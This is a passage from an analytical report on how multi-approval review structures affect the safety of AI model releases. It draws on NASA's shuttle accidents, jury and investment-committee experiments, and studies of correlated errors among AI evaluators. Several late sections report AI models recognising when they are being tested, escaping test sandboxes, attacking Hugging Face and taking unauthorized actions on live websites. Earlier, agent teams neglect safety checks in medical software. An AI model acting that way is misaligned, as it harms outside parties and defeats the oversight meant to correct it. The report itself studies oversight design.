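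Sah and Stiglitz's simplest model also holds p2, the probability that a reviewer approves a bad project, fixed. In Vaughan's account it rose, because each safe return made reviewers more willing to approve a dangerous launch, while the structure stayed the same. If p2 rose from 0.3 to 0.9, even four fully independent vetoes would let through 66% of unsafe launches.

NASA's specialist safety reviewers could do little to correct this. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident found that the chief engineer, responsible for safety across NASA, had a staff of 20. One of them spent 25% of the time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10%. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, noted that safety work at NASA's field centers was subordinate to the projects it was supposed to oversee. Vaughan points out that NASA had also cut its safety staff while it was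 flying more often. Its safety organization couldn't run its own tests to challenge the engineers' conclusions.

### When a warning needs approval

On the evening before the launch, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida held a two-hour teleconference. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C). That was the temperature of the coldest launch so far, which also had the worst O-ring damage. The forecast was much colder. But some of the engineers' own charts contradicted the 53-degree limit, and managers at Marshall attacked the analysis.

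Thiokol then left the call to confer, and four of its managers reversed the recommendation without the engineers. When the Marshall managers asked whether anyone had more to say, nobody spoke. Vaughan found that Thiokol's engineers still objected. She also found that many people at the other sites had agreed with them and were preparing to cancel the launch, but neither group knew about the other.

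Thiokol formally had a veto, but in practice its warning needed approval. Thiokol's managers had to stand by the warning, and Marshall's managers had to accept the analysis and then take it to their own superiors. Vaughan doesn't use Sah and Stiglitz's model, but for launches this resembles their polyarchy, in which a project stops only if every reviewer rejects it.

Suppose four offices judge each launch independently, and as accurately as the reviewers in the running example. If any one of them can stop a launch, 0.8% of unsafe launches and 41% of safe ones go ahead. If all four must object to stop it, 76% of unsafe launches and 99.8% of safe ones go ahead. The second pattern looks more like that of an agency whose reviews rarely delayed anything, although most of its launches may have been safe.

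Something similar happened in 2003, when foam insulation hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked several times for satellite photographs of the damage. The mission manager refused, in some cases because the requests hadn't gone through the required reporting hierarchy, and Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth. A hierarchy rejects more of whatever it reviews, including requests for a safety check. An AI developer that wants the caution of a hierarchy should therefore require many approvals to release a model but only one to test it further or hold it back.

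### Structure or culture?

NASA's reforms after the Challenger accident could have shown whether structure or shared belief mattered more. The Presidential Commission had called for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over all safety work in the agency. NASA created a new office whose head reported directly to the agency's Administrator. It also let engineers attend every level of the Flight Readiness Review instead of only the lower ones, and had astronauts sign the final launch authorization. Yet engineers and managers came to treat foam strikes much as they had treated O-ring damage, and NASA lost Columbia 17 years after Challenger.

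Someone who blames structure can reply that NASA added reviewers but never made the most important change, which was to add an independent veto. Each field center kept its own safety organization, which reported to the center's director and got its money from the activities it oversaw. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found the same weakness in NASA's safety oversight of the 1960s, a "loose federation" run by contractors and project offices.

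Vaughan agrees that the new office lacked authority, but also blames budget pressure from the White House and Congress and a culture in which flying with known flaws had become normal. Two accidents at one agency are too few to separate these causes. Slater and Pomeroy (2024), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, warn against explaining the accident by any single cause, including the normalization of deviance. Heimann also later looked beyond the approval structure. *Repeated Failures in the Management of High Risk Technologies* (Heimann 2005) uses both shuttle accidents to illustrate "cycles of failure" with political and organizational causes.

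Drug approval is a useful comparison because the people harmed by a wrongful rejection may be easier to see. Heimann's *The control of the use of beneficial but potentially dangerous technologies* compares NASA with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had to decide on new AIDS drugs that promised great benefits but carried serious risks. Political leaders tell such agencies not to hold back important advances, but also to prevent major accidents. Comparing two agencies can show how these pressures shift, but it can't provide error rates like those Csaszar calculated for 609 funds.

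Vaughan compares NASA with American air traffic control, which has also been underfunded for decades but has largely stayed safe. A controller who can't safely take another plane can answer "unable," and the controller sending it must then hold it. This veto takes effect at once and needs nobody's permission. Controllers also argue openly with one another and with management, and have a union to back them. But they handle standard aircraft all day, while every shuttle flight was partly an experiment, so their safety record may be due as much to practice as to how they are organized.

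### What carries over to rare disasters

Before the Challenger disaster, all 24 of NASA's shuttle missions had returned safely. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Presidential Commission, criticized NASA in an appendix to its report for treating these successes as evidence of safety when the damaged O-rings were warnings. Engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100, and managers at around 1 in 100,000. The 24 flights did little to settle the disagreement, because even with a 1 in 25 chance of loss per flight, NASA would have had a 38% chance of completing them all safely.

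Refusals are even less informative. A fund can track the price of a stock it rejected, but nobody can find out whether a grounded shuttle would have been lost. Delays have immediate drawbacks, while most wrongful approvals look correct until something breaks. An organization that learns from this kind of experience will probably become more lenient over time, whatever its structure. The same could happen to an AI developer whose models are dangerous in ways that rarely show.

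The fund results also can't be used to estimate how much safer a second veto would make AI releases. Fund managers could barely tell good stocks from bad ones, and a useful safety team would have to do much better. A fund can also survive thousands of bad purchases, since none of them does much harm by itself. But as with the funds, requiring more approvals lets fewer projects through, provided that each reviewer can really refuse.

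Measuring the effect on AI releases would take far more cases than any developer has. In the running example, a second veto cuts the chance that an unsafe model is released from 30% to 9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 55 unsafe models under each arrangement. If one candidate in ten is unsafe, that means about 550 candidates under each, and someone would have to know which ones were unsafe. In laboratory studies of voting, researchers can collect many decisions and assign the rules at random, but the subjects have little at stake.

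A developer could learn more by deliberately making some models unsafe, putting them through its normal review process without telling the reviewers, and counting how many each reviewer approved. This would estimate p2 directly and show whether the reviewers were becoming more lenient. The estimate would cover only dangers that the developer already knew how to build into a model, so p2 could be much higher for unfamiliar dangers.

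## Do reviewers relax when others must also approve?

Reviewers may also become more lenient because they know how many other people have to approve. The basic model leaves this out because it keeps p1 and p2 fixed. But a reviewer with six colleagues who can each stop a release has reason to set a lower standard than someone who decides alone. The offices in Sah and Stiglitz's cut-off model lower their standards in this way. If reviewers relax enough, the extra vetoes add no protection.

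### What the other approvals imply

Suppose a reviewer in a two-layer hierarchy doubts that an AI model is safe. Refusing it makes a difference only if the other reviewer approves, since the model is blocked otherwise, so the reviewer should decide as if the other has approved. In the running example, the other reviewer's approval raises the odds that a model is safe to 24 to one, and the reviewer's own doubt lowers them to about 6.9 to one. If the harm ratio is 5, the reviewer should approve the model despite the doubt. Someone deciding alone with the same doubt should refuse it, because the odds are then only 2.6 to one.

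Political scientists call this strategic voting, as opposed to sincere voting, in which people go by their own evidence alone. A veto is worth having only if a doubtful reviewer should use it, so 6.9 is also the break-even harm ratio for a second veto. With seven vetoes and a harm ratio of 1,000, a doubtful reviewer whose six colleagues approve faces odds of about 925 to one, which is below 1,000, and should still refuse. An eighth veto would raise the odds to about 2,500 to one, and the reviewer should then approve.

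Reviewers whose own evidence is only a yes or no therefore have reason to relax when an organization has more vetoes than the harm ratio justifies, or when they think an unsafe model would do less harm than the rule's designers thought. Reviewers with more finely graded evidence have reason to relax at least slightly in any chain of vetoes.

### Unanimous juries

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, applied this reasoning to juries that must reach a unanimous verdict. In the model, each juror privately receives an imperfect signal of guilt or innocence, and the jurors vote without talking. A juror whose signal points to innocence realizes that their vote matters only if the other eleven all vote to convict. Those eleven votes look like much stronger evidence than one signal, so the juror is tempted to convict too. People often assume that requiring unanimity protects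 innocent defendants but lets more guilty ones go, and this temptation can weaken that protection.

If every juror with an innocent signal voted to convict, though, the other eleven votes would contain no information. In equilibrium, where no juror could do better by voting differently, jurors with an innocent signal vote to convict only some of the time. They do so just often enough that a juror with an innocent signal would be undecided if the other eleven voted to convict.

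The same calculation works for AI releases. Let s be the probability that a reviewer with doubts approves anyway. A reviewer then approves a safe model with probability a = 0.8 + 0.2s and an unsafe one with probability b = 0.3 + 0.7s. With n vetoes, a doubtful reviewer is undecided when

9 × (a/b)ⁿ⁻¹ × 2/7 = h.

The left-hand side gives the odds that a model is safe when n − 1 reviewers approve it and one has doubts. The table shows the results for a harm ratio of 1,000.

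| Vetoes | Safe models released, sincere reviewers | Unsafe models released, sincere reviewers | Safe models released, strategic reviewers | Unsafe models released, strategic reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21% | 0.022% | 21% | 0.022% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.0006% | 17% | 0.023% |
| 14 | 4% | 0.000005% | 15% | 0.024% |
| 20 | 1% | almost none | 13% | 0.024% |

Every extra veto makes unsafe releases much rarer if reviewers vote sincerely. But if they vote strategically, going from seven vetoes to twenty makes both kinds of error slightly more common, because a doubtful reviewer then approves about half the time. Feddersen and Pesendorfer likewise found that under a unanimity rule both errors may be frequent, and a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant. They also found that many other rules, including a simple majority, lead to far fewer errors of both kinds. In the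 running example, a committee that requires 14 approvals out of 20 releases about 0.03% of unsafe models, which is close to the rate with twenty strategic vetoes, but it releases 91% of safe ones.

In these examples, strategic reviewers with fourteen vetoes achieve a net value of about 108 per thousand candidates, compared with 40 for sincere reviewers, because they partly correct a rule that is too strict. But they can do this only if they use the right harm ratio. If seven strategic reviewers counted only the company's own losses, and so used a ratio of 20 when the true one is 1,000, they would release 4.2% of unsafe models instead of 0.022%, and the world would lose about 3,800 units instead of gaining 167.

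### Mistrials and discussion

Real jurors talk to one another, and a jury that can't agree usually produces a mistrial, not an acquittal. Coughlan (1997), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, added each feature to the model separately. In both cases, jurors do best by voting sincerely under some conditions, and unanimity then performs better than any other rule.

Mistrials make it less risky for a juror to vote on a private doubt, because holding out against eleven others no longer frees the defendant and leads at worst to another trial. A refusal that sends an AI model back for more testing would have a similar effect. Making refusals final puts more pressure on doubtful reviewers to go along with the rest.

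Discussion helps because jurors no longer have to guess what the others know. If they agree on how much evidence a conviction requires, they can pool their signals and vote based on all of them. Reviewers who disagree about the harm ratio have less reason to share what they know. Someone who wants to release a model may keep quiet about a small doubt, since a single colleague who takes it seriously could block the release. In Chen (2002), *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen remarks that unanimity apparently "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought." Coughlan's reply therefore applies best to reviewers with similar aims, which a company's product managers and a government safety office may not have.

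### Voting on start-ups

At the venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson, promising start-ups, including some that later succeeded, often failed to win enough votes from the investment committee. The firm therefore lowered its approval threshold to a single vote. According to Piezunka and Schilke (2023), in *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, members then became much less willing to vote yes, and the firm didn't get the increase in investments it had hoped for.

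A single firm's experience proves little, so Piezunka and Schilke ran ten experiments with about 3,500 people, mostly working professionals. Participants played partners in a venture capital firm, read short descriptions of nine start-ups, and voted on each one. Everyone read the same descriptions, which were based on real companies with the names changed, but the experimenters randomly varied how many votes an investment needed.

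| Participants and rules compared | Yes votes out of 9, lower threshold | Yes votes out of 9, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 140 MBA students, one yes or two | 2.86 | 3.89 |
| 225 seminar participants, one yes or three | 3.74 | 4.65 |
| 232 seminar participants, three noes to block or one | 4.66 | 5.26 |
| 99 executive MBA students, one yes or two | 2.96 | 3.86 |

In every experiment that varied the threshold, people voted yes more often when an investment needed more support. The MBA students approved 36% more ventures when the rule required two votes, a difference of 0.82 standard deviations. The comparison closest to a hierarchy was between a rule that let any one member veto an investment and a rule that required three no votes to block it. Members with a veto approved 13% more ventures.

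Piezunka and Schilke also tested whether people reasoned as Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors do. Under the one-vote rule, they asked some participants to write about a case in which theirs was the only yes vote and what this implied about the start-up. These participants approved 3.45 ventures on average, compared with 3.84 for those who wrote about something else. In a separate experiment, people's beliefs about how likely their vote was to be decisive didn't explain the effect of the threshold. This suggests that participants drew conclusions from how others must have voted, although Piezunka and Schilke allow that people may also have felt less responsible when the rule required more votes.

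Team members voted yes more often when a venture needed two votes instead of one, which offset roughly half of the stricter rule's effect. In the two experiments that Piezunka and Schilke ran in person, teams that needed one yes backed 6.6 ventures on average. Under the two-vote rule, the same votes would have led them to back 3.8, or 2.8 fewer. Teams that did need two votes backed about 5.4, or 1.2 fewer. With just 49 teams, the difference of 1.2 wasn't statistically significant, so the change in voting may have offset the rule's effect completely.

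The stakes were also very different from those of an AI release. In the experiment with MBA students, backing a successful company earned a team two points and backing a failure lost it one, a harm ratio of 0.5. Reviewers who fear a catastrophe might relax less than the students did, or they might rely even more on someone else's second look.

### Who changes, and in which direction?

Piezunka and Schilke compared committees with one another, not with people deciding alone, so their results could mean that people relax under strict rules, become more careful under lax ones, or both. *Context and Aggregation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2021) included people who worked alone.

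Their 176 participants judged pictures of a red circle on a line. The circle's size and position determined whether a picture was good or bad, and participants learned to tell the difference by trial and error. After 100 practice pictures, some continued alone while others joined an anonymous partner in a hierarchy or a polyarchy. Each person or pair then judged 200 more pictures, gaining a point for accepting a good one and losing one for accepting a bad one. The table shows the error rates on the last 50 pictures for the basic version of each structure.

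| | Alone | Hierarchy of two | Polyarchy of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad pictures accepted | 11% | 7% | 24% |
| Good pictures rejected | 15% | 29% | 4% |

The structures produced the errors that Sah and Stiglitz predicted. Members of hierarchies did relax, setting a lower bar than people working alone, but not by enough to cancel the effect of the second veto. Members of polyarchies mostly failed to raise their bar, although doing so would have earned them more. Christensen and colleagues suggest that people in a hierarchy notice how much they depend on their partner because every acceptance needs both of them, whereas people in a polyarchy can more easily forget their partner because either one can accept a picture alone.

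At Draper Fisher Jurvetson, by contrast, members seem to have become more careful when one vote was enough. Partners may think harder about being the only supporter of an expensive investment than students do about a red circle. The experiment also had only 15 to 18 pairs or individuals under each arrangement, so a small increase in caution could have gone undetected.

Members of hierarchies also became worse at telling good pictures from bad ones, which is more worrying for safety reviews. Requiring approval from two people who were as accurate as those working alone, and who made independent errors, would have let through about 1.3% of bad pictures, but the hierarchies let through 7%. Part of this gap probably arose because some pictures were hard for everyone. But Christensen and colleagues also found that acceptance depended less on a picture's quality in hierarchies than among people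 working alone.

They think poorer feedback was the main reason. When two people have to agree, it's harder for either to learn who made a mistake, and the second person sees only pictures that the first has already approved. Some people may also have put in less effort because they expected their partner to check. Relaxed standards at least let more good projects through, whereas poorer judgment raises both kinds of error.

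### Sharing the blame

People may relax even when they can learn nothing new from other people's votes. In an experiment by Feess and co-authors, groups voted on whether to take money meant for charity, and members were more likely to vote for taking it when taking it required more votes. The participants presumably knew what the charity would lose, so they had little to learn from one another's votes. Sharing the decision may have made them feel less guilty.

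Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and something similar can happen among AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told it should catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how to balance safety against cost.

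With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, software built by teams of agents had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than software built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with two other Anthropic models, and 5 points or less with two more. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and less likely to fix a danger they had noticed. Testing the program, noticing dangers and fixing them together accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage.

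These results show that required approvals can fail to restore caution. In some teams a reviewer had to approve each coder's work before it counted as finished, and in others the reviewers were also told to consider the safety of the whole system. Neither arrangement reliably closed the gap between teams and single agents. The results don't measure how much a veto relaxes a reviewer, because the agents weren't voting on whether to release anything. On a second task, recommending news articles, teams of Mythos Preview agents did almost as well as single agents, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap for the other models.

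### Managers who pass on less

Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate Hierarchy and Vertical Information Flow Inside the Firm*, found what looks like the opposite effect. Managers who screened ideas for improving a company's operations sent fewer of them up to their superiors in steeper hierarchies. If this holds for other kinds of review, an extra layer makes reviewers stricter, and a long chain rejects even more good projects than the basic model predicts.

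Both findings can be true because the reviewers were in different positions. Piezunka and Schilke's participants voted at the same time and in secret, and their team shared the result. A manager who sends an idea up for approval exposes their judgment to superiors who may control their career. Rejecting the idea attracts much less attention. The manager may also see little point in backing an idea that someone higher up will probably turn down.

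Whether a safety reviewer relaxes may therefore depend on which decisions their superiors will blame them for. If executives want a release and resent delays, refusing is risky for the reviewer, and knowing that others will check makes it easier to approve. If a regulator reads every approval and looks for mistakes, approving is the riskier choice for the reviewer. Two projects with the same number of vetoes could therefore have very different error rates.

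### How much relaxation cancels a veto?

If one careful reviewer approves 30% of unsafe models, two reviewers with vetoes do worse once each approves more than √0.3, or about 55%, of them. A chain of seven does worse once each reviewer approves more than about 84%.

The experiments suggest smaller changes than that. If reviewers' willingness to approve unsafe models increased as much as the MBA students' willingness to approve start-ups, p2 would rise from 30% to about 41%. Two reviewers would then release about 17% of unsafe models, which is nearly twice the 9% in the basic model but much less than the 30% a single reviewer would release. In Christensen and colleagues' experiment, too, pairs in a hierarchy accepted fewer bad pictures than people working alone.

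But small changes multiply in a long chain. If each of seven reviewers approves 41% of unsafe models, the chain releases about 0.19% of them, nearly nine times as many as before. At a harm ratio of 1,000, those models would do about 188 units of harm per thousand candidates. That harm would cancel the benefit of the 189 safe models the original seven-layer hierarchy releases, although relaxed reviewers would also release more safe models.

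### Keeping someone responsible

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways of making teams as cautious as single agents. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the whole system's safety didn't work reliably, and neither did giving the team a group chat. Appointing one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better. The most reliable approach combined a safety lead with a written safety specification that the manager shared with everyone. On the sepsis task, this made teams about as cautious as single agents, whichever model was used. On the news task, it closed most of the gap in caution for all but one model. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models might respond differently.

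An AI developer could likewise name one person who is responsible for the safety of each release and can order tests or repairs. The authority matters because the safety leads in the experiment could fix problems themselves. A reviewer who can only refuse approval has to rely on someone else to find and repair the fault, and may feel less responsible for doing either. The other required approvals should stay in place, since the responsible person will still miss some unsafe models.

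Giving reviewers evidence of their own may also keep them from relying on one another. In their experiment with executive MBA students, Piezunka and Schilke blurred part of the text about some start-ups and told participants that their teammates could read it. For other start-ups, participants had information that their teammates lacked. The threshold had a large effect on participants' votes when they knew less than their teammates, but no detectable effect when they knew more.

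It would be safer to have at least two reviewers investigate each serious danger separately than to give each reviewer a specialty, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. If only one reviewer can judge a model's biological dangers, the others may defer to that person, leaving a single effective veto on the question.

Discussion before a vote helps too. Without it, participants approved 29% more start-ups when the rule required three votes instead of one. After a discussion, the difference was 9%. Piezunka and Schilke recommend that committee members say how well informed they are and share their information before they vote. They also suggest hiding the threshold, since people can't adjust to a rule they don't know. Hiding it might work inside a company, but it would be hard to do on a safety board whose voting rules are set out in a public law.

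## Do reviewers make their mistakes independently?

Reviewers who have their own evidence are also less likely to all be wrong about the same AI model. Most of the calculations so far assume independent errors, but when a bad release could do enormous harm, even a small correlation between errors can cancel the benefit of extra vetoes.

### One shared judgment

Suppose that with probability r the reviewers all share a single judgment, perhaps because they rely on the same misleading test, and that they judge independently the rest of the time. A hierarchy of n layers then approves a project with probability

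rp + (1 − r)pⁿ.

Adding layers shrinks only the second term, so an unsafe model still passes with probability at least r × p2, however many layers there are. If reviewers share a judgment one time in ten and each approves 30% of unsafe models, at least 3% of unsafe models get through. The table shows how this affects the running example at a harm ratio of 1,000.

| Vetoes | Unsafe models released, r = 0 | Unsafe models released, r = 10% | Net value, r = 0 | Net value, r = 1% | Net value, r = 10% |
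|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 11% | −8,424 | −8,633 | −10,510 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 3.7% | −441 | −730 | −3,325 |
| 7 | 0.02% | 3.0% | +167 | −128 | −2,778 |
| 14 | almost none | 3.0% | +40 | −254 | −2,892 |

When r is 10%, no number of approvals makes release worthwhile. Four layers give the best ratio of safe to unsafe releases, but they still let through one unsafe model for every 108 safe ones. If the harm ratio is above 108, a hierarchy of these reviewers does best by releasing nothing.

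Reviewers who share a judgment act as one reviewer, and one reviewer loses 29,280 units per thousand candidates. The value of any hierarchy or committee is therefore a weighted average of that loss, with weight r, and its value when errors are independent. Seven reviewers who can each veto a candidate break even only if r is below about 0.6%. For the committee of 25 that requires 17 approvals, the limit is about 2.8%. Even if reviewers made no mistakes when judging independently, the group would break even only if r were below 3%.

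Shared judgments also make the results of hierarchies and polyarchies more similar. With two reviewers and an r of 50%, the hierarchy releases 19.5% of unsafe models instead of 9%, and the polyarchy releases 40.5% instead of 51%. The break-even harm ratio stays at 6.9 because split decisions halve for both safe and unsafe models. The same condition therefore determines which structure is better, but the difference between them is smaller. Competing developers who make the same mistakes are less dangerous than independent ones in this respect, since a second developer is less likely to release a model the first refused.

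### Juries with correlated votes

Political theorists have studied the same problem in majority voting. According to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, if each voter is right more often than not and votes independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) points out that there is little reason to add voters whose votes are highly correlated, because they will vote the same way.

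*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews later work on how much correlation a group can tolerate. In 1992, Ladha derived conditions under which a majority of correlated voters does better than the average voter, and showed that groups whose members err in opposite directions can do especially well. In 2017, Pivato showed that very large groups can find the truth if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. In the shared-judgment model, the average covariance never becomes small, because each new reviewer is as closely correlated with the others as the first two were with each other.

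In some models of dependent voting, an opinion leader influences the voters. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates these models into correlation coefficients. The shared-judgment model is easy to translate because r is the correlation between two reviewers' verdicts on projects of the same kind. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses an equivalent formula for two AI overseers. If each accepts a false claim with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept it with probability p² + ρp(1 − p).

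With more than two reviewers, the correlation alone doesn't determine how many unsafe models pass. Suppose each unsafe model has its own chance of getting past a reviewer, and the reviewers judge it independently given that chance. If the chances follow a beta distribution (a standard curve for values between 0 and 1) with a mean of 30%, and the correlation between reviewers is again 0.1, seven layers release 0.4% of unsafe models instead of 3%. If safe models' chances vary in the same way around a mean of 80%, the best number of layers rises to twelve, with a net value of about 121. More vetoes can therefore make up for dangers that are hard to see, but not for one that every reviewer misses.

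### Why AI reviewers might be wrong together

A model that behaves better under test than in use is a danger of the second kind. The safety team, the chief executive and the board may all have to approve its release, but they are likely to look at the same test results. If those results are misleading, they will mislead all three. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it, among the reasons testing only the final version of a model isn't enough.

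Senior reviewers also depend on what their subordinates choose to pass on, as NASA's did. If the safety team leaves a worrying result out of its summary, the board can't consider it. Colleagues at one company may also have similar training and agree about which dangers are realistic before they look at any evidence.

Nobody seems to have measured how often the people who approve AI releases make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters. The correlation could well be higher for reviewers who work in the same building and read the same documents.

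### AI systems as evaluators

Developers increasingly use AI systems to check other AI systems, and researchers can measure the checkers' errors directly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct.

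The nine models had an average error correlation of 0.39. To show what this means for a panel, Kohli used a standard formula for the number of independent votes that would be equally informative:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The nine models' votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and at that correlation no panel, however large, could exceed 2.6. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. If the models had erred independently, it would have been right about 94% of the time. Human annotators' votes were much closer to independent, equivalent to about 5.8 independent votes.

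All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The shared-judgment model, given the same error rate and correlation, predicts about 127. The version in which items vary in difficulty predicts about 47, so it fits these mistakes much better. Adding reviewers like these would therefore keep helping, but very slowly. In the running example, with a correlation of 0.39 and a harm ratio of 1,000, a hierarchy would need about 165 vetoes to break even.

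Some of the 51 items may also have been ambiguous, since Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed. But ambiguity can't explain everything, because other researchers found similar results on different tasks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of models to check labels for online shopping.

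| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open-weight models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three leading models in the third row were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. At those rates, a second model would catch only about 40% of the first one's mistakes, compared with 92% if their errors were independent.

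Better models seem to share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had made them. Models used as graders also tended to overrate models weaker than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

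The cause of the correlation between models' errors is unclear. When Hossain and colleagues gave three open-weight models extra training on people's preferences, a common step in making chatbots, the models' errors became slightly less correlated. Controlling for each question's difficulty, measured by the weaker models' performance, barely changed the correlation among the leading models.

Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. *SynthAVE* reports a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, but Hossain and colleagues found that correlations between leading models were almost the same whether or not the models shared a provider. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using probes that read a model's internal activity instead of its answers. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families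 lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, mixed pairs accepted slightly more false claims than same-family pairs.

Accuracy can matter more than independence. If two reviewers with vetoes each approve 30% of unsafe models and r is 50%, together they release 19.5% of those models. Halving r lowers this to about 14%, while halving each reviewer's error rate lowers it to about 9%. A developer that replaced a good evaluator with a weaker but more unusual one could easily end up worse off.

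Disagreement between models is still worth investigating. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. But on 98% of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right. The votes didn't show which one, so a lone objection is a good reason to run more tests but a poor basis for a final decision.

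### Are separate developers more independent?

Different companies have different managers, internal data and commercial interests, which should make their mistakes less alike. But their researchers read the same papers, use many of the same benchmarks and move between companies. Their AI evaluators may not differ much either. In Kim and colleagues' data on multiple-choice questions, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than comparable models from different companies.

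Developers also hire the same outside testers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that in 2026, models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all reached the internet and compromised outside organizations during cybersecurity tests run by Irregular, a start-up. The companies blamed a misconfiguration involving Irregular. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) calls this a single point of failure in how companies test leading models. The incidents show how one supplier's mistake can affect three competitors at once, though they weren't decisions to release a model.

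Common standards could have a similar effect. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are planning a joint safety standards body. Good standards could make every developer's reviews more accurate, but if the standard tests missed a danger, every developer that relied on them would miss it too.

Developers can still learn from one another's failures. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which models had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. It might have found these incidents eventually without OpenAI's disclosure.

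That internal review missed some of the affected runs, including a fourth incident, from January. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for an outside investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, partly with its own models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That search found no other cases as serious, but if Claude tends to overlook certain kinds of misbehavior, it could also overlook them in its own transcripts.

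METR also investigated the Hugging Face attack and found it was much larger than previously believed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute found a separate problem by testing under different conditions. It deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions on live websites and systems, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges.

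It is rarer for one developer to evaluate another's models directly. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for problems such as flattering users and helping people misuse AI. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models, but saw some concerning behavior in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. This shows that competitors can criticize each other frankly, though OpenAI may already have known about the behavior. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reports that the two companies later came close to a deal for another round of testing.

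### A fresh look or a second signature

An outside reviewer who only reads the developer's own report and agrees with it adds little. Suppose the first reviewer approves 30% of unsafe models, and the second shares the first one's judgment 90% of the time and otherwise judges independently with the same error rate. If both must approve a release, they release 28% of unsafe models. A second reviewer who examined fresh evidence and shared the first one's judgment only 20% of the time would reduce this to 13%.

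METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports include examples close to both extremes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, though it did neither. Reviewers who see only the report can find gaps in its argument, but they can't discover a test result that it leaves out.

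Even so, careful reading can be useful. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report, on the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no." It concluded that the report's evidence didn't support its claim of very low risk. METR still agreed with the claim, partly because of its own tests of the model. Without that separate evidence, it would probably have had to reject a conclusion it thought was correct. Fresh evidence can therefore prevent wrongful rejections as well as wrongful approvals.

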